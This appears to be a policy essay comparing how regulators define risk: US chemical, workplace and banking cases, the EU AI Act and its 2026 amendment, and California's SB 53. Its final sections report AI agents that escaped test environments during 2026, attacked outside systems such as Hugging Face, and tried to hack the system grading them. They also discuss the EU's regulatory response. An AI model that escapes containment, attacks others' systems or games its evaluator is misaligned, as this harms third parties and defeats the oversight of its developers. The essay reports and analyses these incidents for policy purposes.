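### How a court read "unreasonable risk"

The EPA needed data to show that a chemical was risky, but it had to show certain risks before it could demand data, according to *Chemical Regulation* by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. By GAO's count, reported by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005), in almost 30 years the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

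The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it ordered a phase-out of nearly all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos was toxic. But he read "unreasonable" as requiring the EPA to weigh the likelihood and severity of injury against the harm a rule would do to manufacturers and consumers. Under the law, the agency also had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. Smith ranked the law's options by burden, with warning labels near the bottom and a ban at the top. The EPA had compared a ban with no further regulation. In Smith's view, it should have started with the least burdensome option, worked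 out the costs and benefits of each one, and shown that nothing milder than a ban would be enough. The law listed seven kinds of restriction, so a chemical with 20 uses could need 140 such calculations.

Smith also examined the ban product by product. The table gives the EPA's estimates as he reported them. The cost per life for the whole rule is calculated from the totals.

| Ban | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
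|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rule | 148 to 202 | $450–800 million | $2–5 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

The rule looks fairly cheap if asbestos counts as one hazard, but parts of it look very expensive if each product counts as a separate hazard. Smith had a point, since money spent on replacing shingles could have saved more lives elsewhere. But he also struck down the part covering brakes and similar products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved. The EPA had not studied whether older vehicles would crash more often with asbestos-free brakes.

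The EPA also counted lives saved only until 2000, although asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, and it listed later lives as an "unquantified" benefit. Smith refused to let that benefit justify the cost of the pipe ban. He also wanted the agency to discount each life from the date of illness rather than the date of exposure, as it had done. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as preventing 0.41 of a death today, so this method gives less weight to hazards that take longer to kill.

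His criticism about substitutes was stronger. Makers of plastic pipe use vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer, and the EPA had declined to compare the two risks. When refiners replaced lead with MTBE, the MTBE polluted groundwater, which shows why a regulator should make that comparison.

Smith sent the rule back to the EPA to try again. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, disagreed with critics who saw the ruling as a reason to rewrite the law. The agency could have done the missing analysis, but it had already spent ten years on one of the best-documented carcinogens in the world. Its officials told GAO that the standard of proof generally discouraged them from trying to ban or restrict chemicals already in use. According to Rothschild (2024), people came to regard the law as a dead letter.

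US asbestos use nevertheless fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, because lawsuits by sick workers had made asbestos ruinously expensive to sell. As with cigarettes, harm fell even though the regulator was weak, but the lawsuits came only after workers had fallen ill.

### The 2016 amendment

In 2016, Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the Toxic Substances Control Act and told the EPA to decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The agency now considers cost only when it chooses a restriction. It can also order tests without first proving a risk, and it must review existing chemicals on a timetable.

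The first big rules under the new wording came in 2024, and two of them reached the Fifth Circuit. One covered methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) explains that the rule banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and limited workers' exposure in the other 13 to 2 parts per million over eight hours, compared with 25 under the existing workplace rule. The court threw out the new rule in September 2026. The judges held that the EPA must find an unreasonable risk in each use separately and may regulate only "to the extent necessary". They also found too little evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment.

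Although Congress had deleted the phrase that defeated the asbestos ban, the court read the remaining words as requiring similar product-by-product proof. The EPA may be able to provide that proof this time. Bergeson (2026) notes in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* that in 2020 the agency had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses.

The other rule banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported. It survived in November only because none of its challengers had shown a right to sue. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the court complains that the industry groups said almost nothing in their opening brief about how the rule injured their members. The judges did not consider whether the EPA had proved its case. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule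 the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, 47 years after the agency started work, and notes that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated.

A Republican draft bill released in January 2026 would change the amendment itself. It would speed up approval of new chemicals and narrow the concerns that the EPA could raise about them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). The health researcher Tracey Woodruff (2026) testified that the changes would significantly weaken the law.

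### "No data, no market"

The European Union shifted the burden of proof to companies with REACH, a regulation that took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more data required for larger volumes. Without a registration, the company can't sell the chemical. The EU can put the most worrying substances on a further list. After a set date, companies need permission to use a listed substance, and to get it they must show either that they control the risk or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.

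REACH has been much better at producing information than at removing dangerous chemicals quickly. By the last registration deadline in 2018, companies had registered about 22,000 substances, but many of the files were poor. About three-quarters of those the agency checked that year lacked important safety information, though it tends to check files that look doubtful. Even if only a third of the substances had adequate files, that would be more than 35 times as many as the EPA had required tests for by 2005.

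The reversal is also incomplete. To restrict a chemical that is not on the permission list, European authorities must still show an "unacceptable risk", which often takes years. The agency estimated in 2021 that the restrictions proposed in the previous five years would bring health benefits of about €2.1 billion a year at a cost of about €0.5 billion. If those estimates are right, each year of delay loses some of the net benefit.

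Delay can help companies even when they bear the burden of proof. Chromium trioxide, which is used in chrome plating and causes lung cancer, had a cut-off date of September 2017. A group of suppliers applied for permission in time, so their customers could keep using it while the European Commission considered the application. The Commission approved most of the uses in December 2020. In April 2023 the EU's highest court annulled much of that decision because the application lacked necessary information, but it let the permission stand for up to another year. Companies therefore kept using the chemical for more than six years after the cut-off date, even though the application had never met the test. Putting the burden of proof on companies protects the public only if the product stays off the market until they meet it, as new medicines do in the United States.

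Europe's asbestos ban also wasn't a result of REACH, because the EU adopted it in 1999 under older rules, before REACH changed who had to supply the data. When GAO urged Congress to reduce the EPA's burden, it contrasted that ban with the EPA's failure.

### A "significant risk" from benzene

Benzene, a component of petrol and a raw material for plastics, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that, since no level was known to be safe, it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It did not estimate how many workers the change would save.

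The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers with a significant risk of serious illness, and that a lower one would reduce it. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene.

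The two figures look a million times apart, but the first is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Somebody who has eight drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 204,000 drinks, which raises the first risk to roughly one in 5,000. The "perhaps significant" risk is then only about five times the "clearly not significant" one.

Stevens did not mean his figures as a fixed threshold. He said OSHA did not have to prove a risk with anything like scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions. In that respect his test resembled the one in the *Ethyl* ruling on leaded petrol, which had let the EPA act on a significant risk before anyone proved harm. But OSHA adopted a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as its guide, and had to estimate the risk numerically for each substance it wanted to control.

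OSHA's estimate for benzene was easily high enough, at about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers over a working life under the old limit. In 1987 it issued the same limit of 1 part per million that the Court had rejected. The nine-year delay produced better evidence, but the epidemiologists William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that exposure above that level during the delay would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people.

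Later rules came slowly. In 1989 OSHA tried to set or tighten limits for 428 substances at once, mostly by adopting values that other bodies had recommended. An appeals court threw out the package in 1992 because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Most American workplace limits therefore still date from around 1970. By GAO's 2012 count, OSHA issued 58 safety and health standards between 1981 and 2010. At that rate of about two a year, separate standards for 428 substances would take over two centuries. GAO also found that each standard took more than seven years on average.

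The benzene ruling was one of several causes. GAO also blamed extra procedures and changing political priorities, and OSHA could have estimated the benzene risk in 1978 if it had wanted to. But the ruling also influenced regulation outside the workplace. Judge Smith cited it as his first authority for placing the burden of justifying the asbestos ban on the EPA.

### The $50 billion line

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required stricter supervision of every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a run, and were tested on how they would cope with a recession. In 2015 Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked senators to raise the $50 billion threshold. His bank was approaching the threshold, and he said the bank did not pose the kind of risk the rules were meant to address.

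In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold for stricter rules to $250 billion in assets, and allowed the Federal Reserve to apply those rules to banks above $100 billion if it saw a need. The Federal Reserve relaxed many of the rules the next year. Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it before that could happen.

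The official review, by Federal Reserve vice chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors were slow to see the bank's weaknesses and to insist on repairs, even though it had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr also blamed the changes that followed the 2018 law. He calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and 17 per cent short in February 2023. Supervisors told his team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one.

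Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, disputed the last part. She thought supervisors already had the powers they needed but had failed to use them, and that the review offered little evidence for blaming the new rules. Both had a stake in the dispute, since Barr had helped design the 2010 law and Bowman had supported relaxing the rules.

Bowman is right that the line can't explain everything, because the 31 warnings show that supervisors knew about many of the problems. The old liquidity rule would not have stopped the run. It generally assumed that companies would withdraw 40 per cent of such uninsured deposits over 30 days, whereas Silicon Valley Bank was about to lose over 80 per cent of all its deposits in two. The recession tests then mostly assumed that interest rates would fall, so they could easily have missed the bank's main weakness. But a shortfall under the liquidity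 rule in December would have given supervisors a plain breach to act on three months before the run. Barr's explanation seems right about the missed warning, but less convincing if it means that the old line would have saved the bank.

Two other banks between the old and new size thresholds, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months. The government feared the panic would spread, so it guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, which Congress had treated as too small for automatic supervision.

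A bank's size measures how much damage its failure could do, but is a poor guide to how likely it is to fail. Suppose a failed bank costs the economy a tenth of its assets. A bank with $200 billion in assets and a 2 per cent yearly chance of failure has an expected cost of $400 million a year. A bank with $1 trillion and a 0.1 per cent chance has an expected cost of $100 million a year, but only this second bank is above a $250 billion threshold. A threshold based on uninsured deposits or losses on bonds would have been much better at catching Silicon Valley Bank.

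Regulators like size because they can check it easily and banks can plan around it, as developers can with computing power in AI laws. A size or computing threshold works best as a first filter, with a duty to check firms below it for other signs of danger. The Federal Reserve had the power to check banks below its threshold, but after 2018 someone had to make the case for using it. The rules also lagged behind banks' growth. Because they used averages over several quarters and allowed time to adjust, Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced its first full Federal Reserve stress test until 2024.

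### Does the hazard matter more than its definition?

These regulators might have struggled under any law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016, UCLA Law Review) argues that successful regulation depends on knowing how a technology causes harm and being able to control it. David Collingridge had pointed out in 1980 that early on, nobody knows enough about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, too many people depend on it.

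Parson thinks governments have often escaped this dilemma. They do well when harm comes from familiar flows of material or energy, such as exhaust fumes, even if the machine producing them is new. They can also succeed with dangers they understand less well if they build precaution into equipment and routine, as with airliners and reactors, or if the danger arises in research they fund. They struggle when scientists have only just discovered how something causes harm, when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when one name covers many different capabilities. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this last group.

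Parson's argument succeeds most strikingly on nuclear power. He cites projections of about 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl and an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. By those figures, replacing the coal plants with Soviet reactors would have caused fewer deaths, even with three Chernobyls a year. The comparison measures safety by deaths, a measure that laypeople in Slovic's surveys found too narrow. Parson also admits that nuclear waste and the theft of weapons material remain unsolved problems.

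The bank failures fit his account well, because a bank run is a human response and much harder to predict than a leak from a pipe. Gene splicing also fits his account, because the public body that paid for the research could also set its rules.

Other cases fit badly. Parson lists ozone depletion among the hard problems because its mechanism was new, but governments agreed a treaty 13 years after the first warning. Lead was a known poison in 1925, yet American regulators did not limit it in petrol until 1973. The best test is to compare different laws on the same hazard. Although asbestos is equally harmful in Europe and the United States, Europe banned it in 1999, while the American ban failed in 1991 and did not return until 2024. Benzene was equally dangerous in 1978 and 1987, but only the 1987 rule survived. The asbestos comparison does not isolate the effect of the legal wording, because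 Europe and the United States also differ in their courts and politics, but it does show that knowing the mechanism is not enough to ensure regulation.

Parson says that even well-understood hazards bring political fights, which advocates of control often lose at first. He also counts legal authority as part of the capacity to control a hazard. The phrase "unreasonable risk" limited the EPA's legal authority, so by his account the definition affects the outcome. It explains some of the difference between regulators with the same job, though the hazard seems to explain how difficult that job is.

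The two are hard to separate for a diffuse technology, because deciding what the name covers is part of the difficulty. A legislature that regulates "AI" as one thing may burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and developers may evade a fixed boundary by making small changes. Parson would start controls earlier, on weaker evidence, and let technically competent agencies tighten, loosen or redraw them. He accepts that this would shift some power from elected bodies to experts. American courts may not allow agencies that much freedom, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that redraws a boundary may therefore have to persuade a court that the law passed by Congress already sets the boundary there.

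## How the European Union defined AI risk

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, deals with the breadth of the word "AI" by defining risk in two ways. It puts duties on some AI systems because of their use and on some general-purpose models because of their capability. Article 3 defines risk in general as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition doesn't specify which harms a company has to look for, and the main disputes about the Act since 2024 have been over that question and when the duties begin.

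### One definition for uses, another for models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by level of risk, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The final law bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are the next level down. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, and safety components of products, for instance in robot-assisted surgery. Before selling such a system, its maker has to manage its risks and show that it meets the law's requirements. Article 6 exempts listed systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that software for reading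 scanned forms could carry the same burden as software that rejects applicants.

A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while lawmakers were working on the bill. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on such models and agreed its terms in December 2023. The chapter's strictest duties concern systemic risk. Article 3(65), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

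"High-impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. A company can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold, so the number is only a first filter, like the asset threshold for banks.

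| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the hazard? | The Commission, then Parliament and the Council | Parliament and the Council, then the experts who drafted a code of practice |
| In what unit? | Use | Capability, presumed from computing power |
| Who has to prove what? | Makers have to show that a system meets the requirements | Developers have to assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission has to show a breach before it can fine them |
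| Who can revise it? | Lawmakers, and the Commission for the list of uses | Lawmakers, and the Commission for the threshold |

As computing gets cheaper, more models pass any fixed threshold for training operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore calls 10^25 operations an initial threshold, and the Commission can change it, according to *CHAPTER V*, a copy of the text from the law firm Hannes Snellman. The experts who wrote the safety part of the code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. But a much higher threshold could miss capable models trained with more efficient methods, and the Commission would then have to add those one by one based on what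 they can do.

### The fight over the code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the method to a code of practice. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the law. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024 and involved more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Besides writing technical rules, the experts had to decide which harms every company must examine.

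The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in March 2025, had two lists of risks. Companies had to assess every risk on the first list. The second contained risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and a company had to assess one of these only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organisation CDT, objected that developers themselves would decide whether to examine these risks. Outside assessors wouldn't correct an omission, because they had to assess only the risks the developer had identified.

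The drafters had a legal reason for the split. If a systemic risk must be "specific to" the most advanced capabilities, then a harm that weaker models cause just as easily isn't systemic, however serious it is. They also thought that other laws handled risks to rights better, including the AI Act's own rules on high-risk systems and the EU's data protection law. And they wanted compliance to be easy, so they started from the safety frameworks that many companies already used.

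By building on those frameworks, the drafters also adopted much of the companies' own definition of risk. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission, complained that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. This approach may have reduced paperwork for companies, but a harm's absence from a company's framework is poor evidence that the law should exclude it.

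The argument from other laws is better, though it has gaps. As CDT points out, the EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users. The rules on high-risk systems don't apply to a product that uses a powerful model for an unlisted purpose. Where they do apply, the product's maker has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information, and the maker usually can't retrain the model.

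In late March, eight of the Act's negotiators rejected the legal argument in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They wrote that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention". The eight included Brando Benifei, who had led the work in Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council. They thought the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks developers must assess. They argued that capability determines whether a model is covered, but that the developer of any covered model has to assess every large-scale risk to health, safety, rights or society.

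Both sides have some support in the text. Article 3(65) ties the risk itself to capabilities, and under recital 111 systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". But recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk, which would be odd if they could never qualify. In EU law a recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it, so the drafters seem to be closer to what the definition means, though the negotiators seem to explain its purpose better. CDT also cites research showing that larger models can be more prejudiced against African-American English even though they process it better. If so, some bias grows with scale and might count as a systemic risk even under the drafters' reading.

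Both sides lobbied hard. The signatories of the civil society letter, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, feared that the drafters were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Their concern was plausible, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign. Meanwhile, technology companies were pressing the Commission to delay enforcing the Act. When the final code appeared in July 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association still called it too prescriptive. Benifei said developers had won "important concessions", but that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and other members of Parliament complained that Parliament wasn't consulted on late changes to the final draft, which most developers had reportedly received in full.

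### A biased model under the final code

Under the final code, companies must always assess four risks: loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which to analyse. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might do this.

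Suppose a new model underrates people who write in a regional dialect. Employers use hiring software built on it to screen five million applications a year, 500,000 of them in the dialect. If the software wrongly rejects an extra 4 per cent of those, 20,000 people a year lose a chance at a job.

The developer starts with the four compulsory risks, but the bias doesn't fit any of them. The closest is harmful manipulation, which means distorting what people believe or do, whereas this bias only makes the model's assessments of people inaccurate.

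Next, the developer considers other risks. Bias is one of the tendencies that METR suggests examining, and 20,000 wrongful rejections a year is large-scale harm. The harm is also hard to correct, because the applicants don't know why they failed. But METR's criteria also include whether the risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities. If an older, weaker model wrongly rejected the same 4 per cent, the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and leave it out. If the older model wrongly rejected only 1 per cent, the new one would add 15,000 wrongful rejections a year, and leaving out the risk would be much harder to justify.

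If the developer selects the risk, it must test for the bias, decide whether the result is acceptable and reduce the bias if necessary. It must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, much as Boeing rated its own software, though the AI Office can question them.

The hiring software is also a high-risk system, so its maker has a separate duty to look for bias. The maker might find the problem but be able to do little except choose another model. If people used the same model as a writing assistant and it gave dialect speakers worse advice, the product would probably not be high-risk. Laws against discrimination would still protect the job applicants, but only those who found out what had happened.

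### The amendment of 2026

The rules on high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the hiring example, the sixteen-month delay would lead to about 27,000 more wrongful rejections, if the rules would have prevented all of them.

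The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records Parliament's position on the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms the June vote. European Parliament Research dates the adoption to 29 May, which is probably an error for 29 June.

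The amendment also narrows what counts as high-risk. The purpose of a safety component must now be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the maker determines that purpose. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify. This keeps harmless features out of the strict rules, but makes the classification depend partly on the maker's stated intention, as it did for decades in the American dispute over nicotine. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment also moves AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules and leaves it mainly to the law on machinery.

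One change, however, made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban covers products made for this purpose. It also covers products that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the maker hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A person who deliberately uses a lawful image generator to make such images also breaks the ban, but one who produces them by accident doesn't.

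The ban has no computing threshold and no minimum number of victims. It would cover the software behind the abuse that Kamala Harris described in 2023. The agenda for that year's Bletchley summit left out programs that could only make images. The ban also requires makers to have safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce misuse.

### Missing standards or politics?

The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act sets general requirements, such as suitable data and human oversight, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without a standard, the company has to work out how much testing is enough. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they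 had published only one standard, on quality management. Many national authorities were also late.

The timing fits this account. In July 2025 the Commission was still refusing to delay the Act, but it proposed the postponement in November, after the standards bodies had missed their second deadline.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, emphasises the politics of the amendment, noting that its supporters spoke of simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. She dismisses most of the changes as cosmetic. She doesn't defend the original timetable either, because she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that lawmakers have only postponed the problem. Mondaq (2026) reports that a deal expected in April was delayed by disagreements over the list of regulated products, a dispute more about scope than timing.

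The rules on general-purpose models took effect without official standards. The Commission hadn't asked for any by October 2026 and relied on the code of practice instead, so missing standards don't make a delay unavoidable. But the code had to serve a small number of developers and one regulator, while the high-risk rules cover a great many companies and authorities in 27 countries, which makes it much harder to do without standards.

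Missing standards seem to explain why lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules, but politics explains much of what they added to the delay. The amendment also changes the meaning of "safety component" and weakens the duty to train staff in the use of AI, and missing standards are no reason to do either. The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules start soon after it confirmed that standards were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, which gave companies certainty but meant the rules would start no earlier if the standards bodies finished quickly.

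Neither account suggests that talk of extinction pushed present harms aside. But Europe's rules on the most capable models are now in force, while its rules on hiring and lending software will not take effect for another year.

### Escapes during testing

Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, examine models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales, which would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. Article 93 also allows it to restrict a model's availability, and Agence Europe quotes Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, as saying that the office can do this in extreme cases. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says that the office can't keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest weapon. He may be right that a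 model could remain available online even if the office restricted it.

Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. Earlier in 2026 the office had 140 employees, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The experts who drafted the safety part of the code had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

The first test came from the agents that had attacked outside computers that summer. Officials told Foo that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission about the incidents before making them public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models,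 and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It wants to know, among other things, whether the attacks hit organisations in the EU. A later incident involving OpenAI's models, which came to light around the start of September, targeted a German website.

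The companies' best defence may be that the law didn't yet apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models before a company puts them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes these models. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. On a literal reading, a developer could have no duty under the Act while its model was breaking into another company, but have to assess the risk of hacking once it put the same model on the market.

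Opponents of that reading include Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't easily fit that definition.

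The Commission has suggested that using a model inside the company might count as putting it on the market. This would cover the incidents, but it could remove most of the exemption, since AI companies routinely use unreleased models in their own work. The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this approach didn't give companies enough legal certainty.

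A narrower argument looks easier to defend. Once a company sells a model, the AI Office can ask how it assessed the risks beforehand, and an escape during testing would be important evidence. Companies that signed the code promised to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The argument also works only if the company releases the model that escaped, whether before or after the escape.

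European lawmakers applied most duties to products and exempted laboratory work, which had been the main target of the biologists' rules at Asilomar. The exemption made sense as long as a model could do little harm before anyone bought it. Lagodinsky now thinks the risk begins with "technological availability", before any release. If the exemption turns out to cover the escapes, he wants lawmakers to update the Act. The last amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

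## How the United States and Britain defined AI risk

Congress has passed no general law on AI risk, so American states have written their own. California and New York define the risk as catastrophe, while Colorado in 2024 defined it as discrimination by software that makes important decisions about people. Other state laws cover companion chatbots, especially for children. The federal government and Britain have changed what their officials treat as AI risk without passing a law.

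### California's two bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, applied to AI models that used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. It barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a comparable harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits.

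Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, which is close to the argument for regulating AI by use. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report, whose lead author was Rishi Bommasani, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

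In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which follows that advice. Like SB 1047, it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what customers use them for, so his objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage the danger and to report serious incidents.

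The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

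- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires both the casualties and one of three kinds of behaviour, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists them side by side, as if any one were enough. An attack with an AI-designed weapon that injured 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall outside the statute's definition. Harm from information that was already public in much the same form would also fall outside it.

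An earlier version of the law set the threshold at more than 100 victims and required outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law halved the threshold but dropped the audit requirement. No frontier model had caused an incident of either size, so lawmakers had no past cases to guide their choice of threshold.

California defines what counts as a catastrophe but lets each company decide when a model might be capable of causing one. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework containing their own thresholds. This resembles Boeing's rating of its own software, except that more of the process is public. A company that makes a material change to its framework, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it dropped persuasion from it, must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

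SB 53 also covers AI work inside the laboratory, which the EU's AI Act mostly exempts. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, though the public can't see them. The duty to report incidents is narrower. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far too small to count as a catastrophe, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had used deception to subvert the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempt to hack the system that graded them might count as such deception.

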